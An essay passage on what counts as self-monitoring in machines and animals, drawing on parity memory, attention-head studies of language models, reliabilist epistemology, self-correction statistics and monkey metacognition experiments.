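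Some memory modules only imitated parity checking. They were made for computers that would not run without parity memory, but they stored no parity bit. Each time the computer read data, the module computed a new bit from that data, so the count of ones always came out even. The check passed whether or not the data was corrupted, so it gave no information about errors.

### Matching digits

Something similar happens inside language models. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) gave four small models, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, short word problems with worked solutions, such as "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." Each model had to complete a sentence about whether the solution was valid. In half of the prompts, they replaced one of the two 13s with a wrong number such as 16. A model got credit only if it rejected the faulty version and accepted the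 sound one. Average scores ranged from about 59% for the weakest model to 99% for Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra training in maths.

To find out how the models did this, Bertolazzi and colleagues estimated how much each internal connection contributed to the verdict. Fewer than 0.1% of the connections were enough to reproduce it. Many of the important ones involved attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier parts of a text to later ones. Bertolazzi and colleagues found that some heads in the lower and middle layers, which they call consistency heads, responded strongly when the digits of the sum matched those of the final answer. These heads compare the two written numbers without doing any arithmetic.

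A check of this kind should fail if the same wrong number appears in both places, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples." As expected, scores on such solutions dropped to between 3% and 41%, and the model that had scored 99% did worst. The experimenters also recorded the pattern of the consistency heads' activity on a solution whose numbers disagreed, amplified it about threefold, and imposed it while the models read a solution with the same error twice. The models became much better at rejecting the repeated error.

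All four models gave the right total every time they were asked for it. But a probe found the correct total mainly in the upper layers, after the middle layers had compared the digits. When Bertolazzi and colleagues added hidden states from layer 22 of Qwen-2.5-1.5B to layer 1, the model's score on repeated errors rose by about 81 percentage points.

The experimenters wrote these solutions, including the mistakes, so the results probably overstate how well the consistency heads would detect a model's own errors. When a model gets a sum wrong and then copies the result into its last sentence, the consistency heads miss the error.

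Matching works much better when the question contains the right number. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, trained a small model to play Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model writes out successive attempts and marks each as working or not. Switching off as few as three attention heads, which draw on the target number in the question, stopped it from recognising a correct solution. So this model does check its own attempts, but it checks them against a number it was given, and most questions do not include the answer.

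### Too low a bar, or a thin kind of monitoring?

The three devices sort as follows.

| Device | Beats chance | Reliable | Domain-general | Depends on the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length rule | Yes, on most tasks | Seldom | Partly | No |
| Parity check | Yes | Yes, if flips are rare and independent | No | Yes, unless an even number of bits flip |
| Consistency heads | Yes, if the numbers disagree | In some models, if the numbers disagree | Not shown beyond simple sums | Only through the disagreement |

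The bars in the table may be too low. The parity check passes three of them, so if it obviously doesn't monitor itself, those three together are not enough. Requiring all four would exclude every device in the table. But domain generality is a strange basis for the whole distinction, because an engineer could achieve it by combining narrow checks for every task the machine performs, such as parity for storage, recalculation for sums, and a dictionary for spelling. The combined system might pass all four bars. Someone who thinks that one parity check doesn't monitor itself probably won't think that a thousand similar devices do. If so, they must be looking for something that is not on the list, such as a representation of the system as the source of the error.

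The alternative is to accept that the parity check does monitor, in a minimal sense. Computer memory with parity has one part that stores data and another that checks it. Information flows from the store to the check, and a failed check typically halts the machine, which is close to Nelson and Narens's picture of monitoring and control. They also require the upper level to contain a model of the lower one, and a single bit recording whether a count should be odd or even is about the poorest model possible. But they set no minimum for the model's quality, and it can be improved by degrees. For example, a Hamming code, which uses several parity bits over overlapping groups of data, can locate and correct a single flipped bit.

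On the thin reading, calling a system self-monitoring doesn't support the conclusions people want to draw from it. If a memory chip monitors itself, then showing that a language model does too is no evidence that the model has a minimal self, unless the chip also has one.

Still, on the thin reading, not everything that is sensitive to errors has to count as monitoring itself. The length rule is a check made by whoever applies it, and the model may not apply it. A model can write 15,000 words and then give its answer without treating the length as a reason for doubt. The same would be true of a rule based on the size of its internal activations. The imitation memory modules don't qualify either, even though they have the right parts in the right places and behave just like real parity memory until a bit flips. On the stricter reading, neither the real nor the imitation modules monitor anything,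 so the difference between them needs another name.

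## How reliable would a monitor have to be?

A monitor can be reliable in that it misses few errors, raises few false alarms, or gets the same score each time someone tests it. None of these guarantees the others. A device that flags every answer misses no errors, a device that never flags raises no false alarms, and each would get the same score every time. Among real systems, OLMo-3 reacted to most planted mistakes but also to many correct steps, whereas Gemma, an open model from Google, raises few false alarms but misses many errors.

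It is easy to measure a system's hit rate and false alarm rate, but much harder to say how good they must be for the system to count as monitoring itself. Philosophers have run into the same difficulty with reliabilism, a well-known theory of justified belief.

### Beliefs that are mostly true

Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, proposed that whether a belief is justified depends on how reliable the process behind it is. Perception, memory and good reasoning can justify beliefs because the beliefs they produce are mostly true, while wishful thinking, hunches and hasty generalisation cannot because they often produce false ones. This view, called process reliabilism, does not require believers to know that their processes are reliable, so it could apply to a system that cannot explain itself. It also allows some beliefs to be more justified than others. Someone who gets a good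 look at a mountain goat from 30 yards away is more justified in believing it is a goat than someone who glimpses it from far away.

A flag resembles a belief that an answer is wrong, so on this model a reliability bar would require flags to be mostly correct. Goldman thought the ordinary idea of justification is vague, so he did not expect a precise cut-off, but he said a process need not be perfect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), the share of true beliefs must be above half, and presumably well above it. The flags in the thousand-answer example would fail, because only 43% of them fall on errors.

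That verdict changes if leaving an answer unflagged also counts as a belief that the answer is right. Of the 720 unflagged answers, 640 are right, or 89%. Across flagged and unflagged answers, the monitor judges 760 of the 1,000 correctly. But a monitor that never flagged anything would judge 800 correctly. When errors are uncommon, a monitor that does nothing can have a higher share of correct judgements than one that detects some errors.

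### Which process gets the score?

Goldman also noticed a deeper difficulty, now called the generality problem. Any belief comes from a process that fits many descriptions, and each description has its own success rate. In an example from Earl Conee and Richard Feldman, Smith looks out of his window on a sunny afternoon and comes to believe there is a maple tree near his house. His process counts as perception, as vision, and as the visual experience of a maple tree on a sunny afternoon.

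The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* presents Feldman's version of the problem as a dilemma. If the description of a process is so narrow that it fits only one belief, the process is completely reliable when that belief is true and completely unreliable when it is false. If the description is very broad, such as "vision", a glimpse in fog and a clear look at noon count as equally reliable.

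The same thing happens with a monitor. Suppose again that 280 of the 1,000 questions are hard, with 120 wrong answers among them, and the other 720 are easy, with 80 wrong answers. The monitor flags 60% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones in each group.

| Process | Flags | Flags on real errors | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging any answer | 280 | 120 | 43% |
| Flagging an answer to a hard question | 104 | 72 | 69% |
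| Flagging an answer to an easy question | 176 | 48 | 27% |

If the cut-off for reliability is 50%, the process that flags a hard question is reliable when judged only on hard questions, but unreliable when judged on all questions.

Philosophers have tried several ways of choosing the description. James Beebe suggested grouping cases that involve the same procedure, then dividing them until no further division would change the success rate. That would score hard and easy questions separately. But Julien Dutant and Erik Olsson objected that some further feature might separate the successes from the failures, so the dividing may not stop until every group contains only true beliefs or only false ones. "Reliable" would then just mean "true". Jack Lyons would divide cases only by variables that affect the processing in a lawlike way, such as lighting for vision. It isn't obvious what those variables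 would be for a language model.

Olsson's own proposal relies on how ordinary people describe the process, because they tend to agree on a middle level of detail. They would probably say that the system "checked its answer", and that description gives 43%. None of these solutions has won wide acceptance.

Goldman later argued that people judge reliability well without solving the problem. Henry watches Geraldine make more than 80% of her basketball shots and can tell that her technique is reliable, even though he couldn't describe it in detail. But Henry would have to be more careful if Geraldine moved much further from the basket. Such changes are common for monitors, because the questions a system receives can become easier or harder.

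### When errors become rare

Even if everyone agreed to score all the flags together, precision would depend on how often the system is wrong. If e is the share of wrong answers, then

precision = (hit rate × e) / [hit rate × e + false alarm rate × (1 − e)]

With 20% of answers wrong, this gives 0.12 / 0.28, or 0.43. Suppose the system improves until only 2% of its answers are wrong, while the monitor still flags 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. In 1,000 answers, the monitor flags 12 of the 20 errors and 196 of the 980 right answers. Precision falls to 12 / 208, or about 0.06, although d' is still 1.1 and the AUROC is still 0.70.

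For half of the flags to be correct at this error rate, the hit rate would have to be 49 times the false alarm rate. A monitor that caught 60% of errors could flag only about 1.2% of right answers. A system that rarely makes mistakes therefore needs a far better monitor than one that often does to reach the same precision.

A real monitor's rates may change as the system improves. As the observer with a single number became more skilled, it got better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, which would partly make up for the rarity of its errors. But *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that stronger models make "deeper" errors, which are harder to correct than the shallow, easily fixed errors of weaker models. If that is right, a better model would make fewer errors but be less likely to correct each one.

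### When is it worth revising?

Precision alone does not settle whether to act on a flag. Suppose that the system responds to a flag by answering the question again. Let p be the precision, r the chance that the new attempt repairs a wrong answer, and s the chance that it spoils a right one. Revising flagged answers raises accuracy when

p × r > (1 − p) × s

This is the same as requiring p to be greater than s / (r + s). If r is 0.3 and s is 0.1, precision must be above 0.25.

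When 20% of answers are wrong, the expected gain per flag is 0.43 × 0.3, or 0.13, and the expected loss is 0.57 × 0.1, or 0.06. The system repairs 36 of its 1,000 answers and spoils 16, so accuracy rises from 80% to 82%. When 2% are wrong, the expected gain per flag is about 0.02 and the expected loss about 0.09. The system repairs about 4 answers and spoils about 20, so accuracy falls from 98% to 96.4%. At these hit, false alarm, repair and spoil rates, revising raises accuracy only when more than 10% of answers are wrong.

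In the case where 20% of answers are wrong, the flags make a difference. If the system ignored them and retried every question, it would correct 60 wrong answers and spoil 80 right ones, so accuracy would fall to 78%.

*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) gives the corresponding rule for a system that revises everything. The repair rate must exceed the spoil rate times the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. That ratio is 3 at 75% accuracy and 19 at 95%. At 95% accuracy, even repairing every error could not make up for spoiling more than about 5.3% of the right answers.

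In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) measured what happened when 29 open models reconsidered their answers without new information. Four of the results show how much the break-even precision, s / (r + s), varies in practice. The maths questions are school word problems, and the reading questions are yes-or-no questions about a passage.

| Model and task | Wrong at first | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Break-even precision | Accuracy change if it revises everything |
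|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 82.6% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 35% | +25.5 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, maths | 20.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 8% | +6.5 points |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, reading | 14.2% | 20.7% | 1.4% | 6% | +1.7 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B, reading | 10.7% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 13% | −1.1 points |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their errors. The smaller one changed right answers to wrong ones more than three times as often, but its accuracy still rose sharply because so few of its initial answers were right. The larger one lost accuracy because about nine in ten of its initial answers were right, which left few errors to correct.

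In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet repaired 41% of wrong answers and spoiled 7.5% of right ones with one correction method, and 47% and 4.5% with another. Its break-even precision was therefore also low, at about 16% and 9%. If second attempts rarely do harm, it can be worth acting on flags that are wrong more than four times out of five, which is far below the standard that reliabilists set for belief. These figures assume that flagged answers are as easy to repair or spoil as any others, but right answers that get flagged may be easier to spoil than most.

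The spoil rate also depends on the task. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models on logic puzzles whose solutions are much easier to check than to find. Revision spoiled at most 2.1% of all answers to these puzzles, compared with up to 13.25% on two sets of difficult reasoning questions. Gemini 3 Pro's score on the puzzles rose from 97% to 100%. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its first clue in about 99% of turns and scored worse. A model that revises almost every clue is using little information about which ones are bad.

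To find out whether selective revision helps, Zhang trained classifiers to decide from a model's first answer whether the model should revise it. For Qwen2.5-7B on the reading questions, accuracy was 80.8% with no revision, 72.3% with revision every time, and 86.0% with the classifier. But for Qwen3-Coder-30B on questions about cause and effect, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, while the classifier left it at 56.1%. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because the surviving records do not rule out that the test questions influenced the choice of classifiers.

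So far, the harm of spoiling a right answer has been treated as equal to the benefit of repairing a wrong one. Zhang's formula includes a weight for cases where they differ, although the experiments do not vary it. In the example with 20% wrong answers, revising flagged answers stops being worthwhile if the harm is more than 2.25 times the benefit. Including the cost of the extra computing would raise the required reliability further.

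### A bar that moves

If this rule defined self-monitoring, a system could lose the ability because someone gave it easier questions or because spoiled answers began to do more harm. Neither change affects anything inside the system. A smoke alarm in a house that never catches fire may go off only when someone burns the toast, but it is still monitoring the air for smoke.

The cost rule determines when to rely on a monitor, but a monitor can exist without being worth relying on. Ordinary capacities also have thresholds that depend on the purpose. Someone whose eyesight is good enough to read a menu but not to fly a plane would fail a pilot's vision test, but they can still see.

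The rule also accepts things that are not monitors. Flagging long answers, as in the earlier example, had a precision of 27%, just above the 25% needed when r is 0.3 and s is 0.1. Revising those answers would repair 36 and spoil about 32.

Setting the bar on hit and false alarm rates alone would be more sensible, since these need not change when errors become rarer or more harmful. But unless we consider how harmful misses and false alarms are, we have little reason to choose a d' of 1 over a d' of 0.8 as the boundary.

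Two indicators on a prominent list of consciousness indicators require metacognitive monitoring, but neither specifies how accurate the monitoring must be. Butlin, Long and colleagues drew the list from scientific theories of consciousness. They published it in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) and later updated it in the journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. HOT-2, named after higher-order theories, requires monitoring that distinguishes reliable perceptual representations from noise. HOT-3, which *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* tests, also requires the system to update its beliefs through such monitoring.

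Leaving out a minimum reliability is reasonable if an indicator only makes consciousness somewhat more likely, because weak monitoring can then count as weak evidence. But if HOT-2 has to be marked as present or absent, judges might disagree about a model that notices about 20% of the patterns that experimenters plant in its hidden states. Without a minimum, even the kitchen scale could arguably pass.

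### Better than an outsider

The required reliability can be set relative to an outside observer instead of as a fixed number. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) propose such a standard for introspection in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. On their account, an AI system introspects if it gets information about its internal states through a process more reliable than any that a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. The process can make mistakes, as long as a third party limited to that much computation would make more.

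Song and colleagues were responding to a looser definition by Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan, under which a model introspects if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the description. They give the example of an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can correctly say that they have a fever, and the fever helped cause them to say so. But anyone else in the room could have learned this by reading the thermometer.

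Their experiments involved another kind of temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a language model chooses its words. They asked two GPT and two Gemini models to write a sentence and then judge whether their own temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the actual setting. In a second experiment, each model judged the temperature behind the other models' sentences as well as its own. The models were no better at judging their own temperature than another model's, and did no better than chance at either.

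The standard applies naturally to errors, by asking whether a system detects its own mistakes better than an outsider could with the same effort. It excludes the kitchen scale. Suppose that the scale has a d' of 1, and so an AUROC of 0.66. An outsider weighs each parcel once on an identical scale and doubts the original verdict more the further the new reading falls on the other side of the limit. Measured in the direction of the original verdict, the new reading averages +0.5 when that verdict is right and −0.5 when it is wrong. The outsider's AUROC is therefore

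Φ(1 / √2) ≈ 0.76

The outsider does better because the noise in the new reading is independent of the noise that misled the original scale.

Language models have not done much better than the scale in comparisons of this kind. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama3-70B to predict from an exam question alone whether it would answer correctly. Its predictions were right 77.6% of the time, against 78.2% for Qwen2.5-72B trained to do the same. When the models could also see the answers, Qwen judged both models' answers better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen knowing more of the subject matter.

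Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, suspected that such tests hide a real advantage, because models often fail on the same questions. Their three models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions, so one model's hidden states can predict another's success fairly well. The researchers trained probes on each model's hidden states as it read a question, then compared the probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Probes on a model's own hidden states had an advantage of about 5% over probes on another model's for factual questions, but no advantage for maths. A model's hidden states may therefore contain some private information about which facts it can recall, though the probes do not show that the model uses it.

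Some models correct their own errors less often than other people's. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) gave 14 non-reasoning models the same mistake either as the user's or as their own. The models often corrected the user's mistake but failed to correct their own, with a "blind spot" of 64.5%. Because the experimenters planted the mistakes, the figure does not estimate how often models miss errors in ordinary use.

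A system can stop meeting the comparative standard without changing. If a company releases a cheap model that is excellent at detecting an older model's errors, the older model could immediately fail the standard. Yet a person doesn't lose the ability to notice their own mistakes when someone else learns to notice them faster. The result also depends on what the outsider is allowed to see. An outsider who sees only the seven data bits in a block of computer memory cannot detect a flipped bit, so the parity check does much better. If the outsider also sees the extra parity bit, they can count the ones just as well, and the parity check has no advantage.

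These objections matter less for Song and colleagues' purpose. They want to know when a model's reports about itself could replace an external evaluation, and that depends on what the evaluators can do. But the standard is too strict as a definition of self-monitoring, because a system and an outsider could both be good at finding the system's errors. Beating a capable outsider is still good evidence that the system has some information of its own.

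### The same score twice

Wherever the bar is set, a system should not pass one day and fail the next. In *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, Rahnev checked how repeatable 17 measures of people's metacognition are. One test compared each person's scores on odd-numbered trials with their scores on even-numbered ones. The two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.86 with 100 trials but 0.42 with 50, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

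Scores from different days agreed much less. In a dataset of 70 people, each tested on six days, no measure had a reliability above 0.75, even with 400 trials. The M-ratio reached only 0.42, compared with 0.84 for d' on the task itself. If scores follow a bell curve and the passing score is the average M-ratio, a correlation of 0.42 means about 36% of people would pass on one of two days and fail on the other. The most repeatable measures depend strongly on task performance, so they may have reflected people's stable skill at the task.

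Experimenters can still use the M-ratio to compare the same people under two conditions, despite its low repeatability. The correlation between days depends on how much people differ as well as on how noisy the scores are, so it can be low simply because everyone has a similar ability. But low repeatability makes the M-ratio a poor basis for sorting individuals into those who monitor themselves well enough and those who don't.

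A language model's results can change with the prompt even when its weights are fixed. Zhang had 11 models reconsider the same yes/no answers under five different instructions. Accuracy fell on average with all five, and least with a neutral instruction. Stronger encouragement to switch answers added more errors than corrections. Reitich found a similar sensitivity when a model revised 357 computer programs that already worked. The model broke 28 of them when given only the task and the program, and 100 when also given supporting material written by another model.

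## Must a monitor work on more than one kind of task?

A monitor can be reliable on one kind of task and useless on all others. Researchers who study animals had to consider this possibility early, because an animal can learn to avoid hard trials without registering anything about its own state of mind.

The first report of metacognition in an animal, from 1995, involved a bottlenose dolphin. The dolphin heard a tone and pressed one paddle if it was at 2,100 Hz and another if it was lower. A third paddle let the dolphin skip the trial and get an easy one. It did worst on tones just below 2,100 Hz, and it was most likely to press the third paddle near that frequency. It may have felt unsure, or it may have learned that tones in that range rarely led to a reward. In the second case, its behaviour would be much like the rule that flags every hard question.

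*Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (Hampton, 2009) describes four mechanisms that could make an animal decline the right trials. The animal might use an environmental cue, such as the pitch of a tone or the length of a delay. It might use its own behaviour as a cue, since animals often hesitate or look back and forth when they don't know what to do, and can learn that hesitation predicts failure. It might also decline through what Hampton calls response competition, which requires no cue. When the animal knows the answer, a strong urge to give it crowds out other responses, and without that urge the animal is more likely to decline. Finally, the animal might introspect, and respond to its own uncertainty or to the weakness of its memory.

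All four could explain the dolphin's behaviour, but experimenters can control for the simpler ones. New stimuli remove the old environmental cues. If the animal must accept or decline before the test appears, it cannot hesitate over the answer first, and declining does not compete with answering. No test detects introspection directly, so researchers can only infer it by ruling out the other three. For the dolphin, Hampton suggested moving the whole task up to between 2,200 and 3,100 Hz. A dolphin that had learned to avoid particular tones would have to learn which new ones to avoid, whereas one that responded to its own uncertainty should decline the hard trials straight away.

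### Raisins under cups

In *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness*, Templer and Hampton (2012) gave six monkeys a series of transfer tests. Templer's 2009 master's thesis, *Memory Monitoring in Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta)*, appears to describe the same experiments and gives detailed figures.

An experimenter hid two raisins under one of four identical cups while the monkey watched, then put up a screen for between 6 and 48 seconds, depending on how long that monkey could usually remember. When the screen came down, the monkey could choose one cup. On two-thirds of the trials, it could instead slide open a panel that always hid one raisin. A guess among four cups earns half a raisin on average, so a monkey that has forgotten does better with the panel. Choosing a cup earns more on average only when the monkey has more than a 50% chance of being right.

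The monkeys found the raisins on 80% of the trials they chose to take, compared with 61% of the trials without a panel. Templer found that the position of the raisins could explain this difference. The monkeys did better when the raisins were under one of the two front cups, and they declined more often when the raisins were under a back cup. When Templer analysed the front and back cups separately, the monkeys did no better on the trials they chose to take than on those without a panel, within statistical error. They might have learned to decline whenever the food went into the back row, without monitoring their memory.

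Three further experiments separated memory from location. In one, the experimenter sometimes left all the cups empty. The monkeys declined 96% of these trials, compared with 31% of ordinary ones. The difference appeared in the first session, and two of the monkeys never tried a cup on an empty trial, so those two could not have learned from failing.

In the next experiment, the delay varied unpredictably. After a 3-second delay, the monkeys were right on 92% of forced trials and declined fewer than 1% of the optional ones. After a 96-second delay, they were right on 29% of forced trials, barely better than guessing, and declined 91% of the optional ones.

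The monkeys might decline any trial that seemed strange, so the last experiment included strange trials that should be easier to remember. In these trials, the experimenter lifted the correct cup a second time to show the raisins. The monkeys declined 33% of these trials and 56% of ordinary ones. The evidence that the second look improved their memory is weaker, because the gain in accuracy on forced trials was significant only by a one-sided test.

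Explanations based on a learned response to cup position, delay or oddity each predict the wrong result in at least one of these experiments, but response competition fits all of them. The panel and the cups were within reach at the same time, so a monkey with a strong memory might have gone straight for a cup, and one with a weak memory might have taken the panel because no cup attracted it. Hampton had avoided this problem in an earlier experiment, in which monkeys chose whether to take a memory test before they saw the possible answers. They still overwhelmingly declined when they had been given nothing to remember.

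### Transfer that took practice

Templer's tests all used the same tray of cups. Brown (2015), in *Rhesus monkeys generalize metacognitive responding across perceptual and memory tasks*, moved monkeys between tasks that had much less in common. Twelve monkeys first learned to pick out a circle of a particular size from three others, and were then given the option to decline trials. Eight of them learned to decline hard trials much more often than easy ones. Brown gave these eight the same option on a series of new tasks, and judged transfer by the first session of each.

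| New task, in order | Did the monkeys decline harder trials more often? |
|---|---|
| Picking a shade of grey | Not reliably; they declined 69% of all optional trials |
| Picking an arc by its length | Partly; more on the hardest trials than the easiest, but with no reliable trend across levels |
| Picking a dot pattern by its rotation | Yes |
| Remembering a picture, with the answers in view | Yes |
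| Remembering a picture, choosing before the answers appear | Mostly; a reliable trend across delays, but the gap between shortest and longest was not quite significant |

In the memory tasks, the same four pictures appeared on every trial, so the monkeys could not have judged difficulty from how the screen looked. Brown considers several explanations for the slow start. The monkeys may have been surprised to see the decline symbol in a new setting, or its meaning may have changed as they used it on more tasks. Brown also trained them on each task until they declined appropriately before moving on to the next, which gave them many chances to learn a more general strategy.

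A system that monitors itself successfully on a new kind of task may still be relying on a cue that works across tasks. In another experiment that Hampton reviews, monkeys bet tokens on whether they had just answered correctly, and they kept betting sensibly when the experimenters switched them from perceptual tests to memory tests. But the monkeys were also slower when they were wrong. Hampton points out that slowness probably accompanies errors in both kinds of test, so the monkeys could have used it to guide their bets throughout. Trace length in reasoning models is a similar cue.

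Response times do not explain every result of this kind. In *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection in monkeys* (2022), monkeys showed their confidence by how long they were willing to wait for a reward. Their waiting times were linked to their response times only when the experimenters disrupted part of the prefrontal cortex, as if the monkeys were then falling back on an external cue. According to *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, none of the usual experimental designs entirely rules out non-metacognitive explanations, but researchers now broadly agree that simple associative learning cannot explain all of the results.

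### Evidence of monitoring, or part of it?

Transfer is evidence of monitoring in all these experiments, because a monkey that immediately declines the hard trials of a new task is probably not relying on memorised features of the old one. That doesn't mean a monitor has to be general. Suppose a monkey could tell whether it remembered where the raisins were, but had no sense of how well it could judge brightness. It would fail to transfer, yet it would still be monitoring its memory, and trials with empty cups could help to show this within a single task. The monkeys that waited for rewards may be a similar, real case. They seemed to use more than external cues, but comparisons between their perception and memory tasks suggested that their metacognition was specific to each domain.

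The argument for requiring generality is stronger when the conclusion is general. If self-monitoring is taken to be a faculty of general intelligence, as in Burnell and colleagues' taxonomy, then a check that works only on stored bits, like parity, is almost no evidence that a system has it. This is a reason to say how much a system monitors, but it doesn't show that a narrow monitor fails to count as one.

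A strict standard would also need a way to count kinds of task. Moving from size to brightness looks like a smaller step than moving from perception to memory, but Brown's monkeys failed at the first and managed the second, although by then they had had much more practice.

### Do people have one monitor or several?

If a monitor had to work on more than one kind of task, some human self-monitoring might not count. A pianist who notices her wrong notes at once may have little idea which words she has misspelt, but she is still monitoring her playing. Psychologists have studied how general this ability is by measuring people's metacognitive efficiency on several tasks and checking whether those who score well on one also score well on the others.

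Results conflict on whether people's efficiency correlates across tasks. *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* (2020) compared four tasks, one on visual perception, two on memory and one on executive function, which covers abilities such as planning. Efficiency correlated reliably in five of the six pairs of tasks, including some, such as visual perception and memory for facts, where people's skill at the tasks did not correlate. *Intention offloading* (2024) found a correlation between two perceptual tasks but none between either of them and a memory task, and argues that most earlier results also favour separate abilities.

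Some of the disagreement may come from the form of the questions. *Cross-Domain Association in Metacognitive Efficiency Depends on First-Order Task Types* (Lee, Ruby and colleagues, 2018) compared an experiment that found a link between perception and memory with one that did not. In the experiment that found a link, people chose between two alternatives in both tasks, whereas in the other experiment they did so in only one task and answered yes-or-no questions in the second.

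Noise is another likely reason. An imperfect measure makes a correlation look weaker than it is, and the usual correction for this is

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of measure A × reliability of measure B)

Rahnev found that the M-ratio's reliability between days was only 0.42. If it were that low in both tasks, a perfectly shared ability would produce an observed correlation of 0.42. An experiment with 24 people would miss this correlation nearly half the time. If the true correlation were 0.5, the observed one would be 0.21, and a researcher would need about 175 people for an 80% chance of detecting it. So finding no correlation may be weak evidence about whether people have one monitor or several. *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* used a hierarchical model, which estimates the correlation while allowing for noise in each person's score.

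Noise can also make people look more specialised than they are. *Domain-General and Domain-Specific Patterns of Activity Supporting Metacognition in Human Prefrontal Cortex* (2018) gave 24 people perception and memory tasks with shapes and with words. It scored how far each person's efficiency differed between perception and memory, with 0 meaning no difference, and found an average of 0.95. Because the score can't be negative, random error in either task pushes it above 0 even for someone whose true efficiency is the same in both. Efficiency was also higher for memory than for perception across the group, which random error explains less easily.

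Even if the true correlation between how well people monitor their perception and how well they monitor their memory were zero, everyone could still be good at both. The best monitors of perception would just not be especially likely to be the best monitors of memory. A standard that requires sensitivity to errors to hold up on other kinds of task is therefore much easier to meet than one that requires a single ability to produce that sensitivity. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, summarise the human evidence as pointing to a hybrid, with some brain regions carrying confidence signals for particular domains and others carrying more general ones. If that is right, people would fail the standard that requires a single ability.

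### Ten models predict their own accuracy

With language models, an experimenter can choose what the monitor learns from and then measure how far it transfers. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, tested ten small open models on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic, which the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The researchers defined a model's accuracy on each question as the probability it gave to the correct option. They then added a small set of trainable weights and a probe to the model, and trained them to predict this accuracy from the question and its options, before any answer. The network could no longer answer questions with the added weights in place, so the monitor was an altered copy of the model that predicted the original's performance.

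Before training, the researchers asked the models to state how likely they were to be right. These estimates had almost no relation to accuracy, with an average correlation of 0.04. After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics left out of the training questions. Some of the improvement may come from the change of method, because the models wrote the first estimates themselves, while a probe read the later ones from their hidden states.

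Yax and colleagues then examined what the trained confidence was following. One candidate was accuracy itself. The other was output consistency, which measures how far the model concentrates its probability on one option, whether or not that option is right:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

M is the number of options, and H is the entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread. Consistency is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when the model puts all the probability on one. A few invented cases with four options show how consistency can differ from accuracy.

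| Probability given to A, B, C, D | Consistency | Accuracy if A is right | Accuracy if B is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

On the medical questions, the confidence of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). It was highly confident on many questions where its accuracy was close to zero, because it reliably picked the same wrong option. It also never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing, although its actual accuracy was lower than that on many questions. On arithmetic, its confidence instead correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

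Yax and colleagues suspected that arithmetic stood out only because its test questions were closer to the training questions. The arithmetic test set fell between the levels of difficulty used in training, whereas the medical and scientific test sets covered separate topics such as ophthalmology and philosophy. So they tested every trained model on every set of questions. For models trained on arithmetic, confidence followed accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on science and medicine. For models trained on science or medicine, confidence followed consistency on every set, including arithmetic. Across 38,581 test questions, confidence followed accuracy less and consistency more as the questions became less similar to the training questions.

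The tracking of consistency also appeared earlier in training. It remained when the researchers attached the probe halfway through the network, while most of the tracking of accuracy disappeared. The probe was therefore unlikely to be just copying consistency from the final layer, where the network computes its answer.

Yax and colleagues describe the two signals as first-person and third-person metacognition. In the first-person kind, confidence follows consistency. It depends on how divided the model is over the present question, so it can work for any subject. In the third-person kind, confidence follows accuracy. It depends on the model's past record with similar questions, and an outsider with the same record could learn to make the same predictions. In Hampton's example of this kind, a psychologist who is asked whether she could answer a six-year-old's question about psychology can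 say yes without searching her memory, and a friend who knows her job could predict this about as well. A strict requirement of generality would therefore exclude the signal that follows accuracy most closely and keep the one that follows hesitation.

### Errors made with confidence

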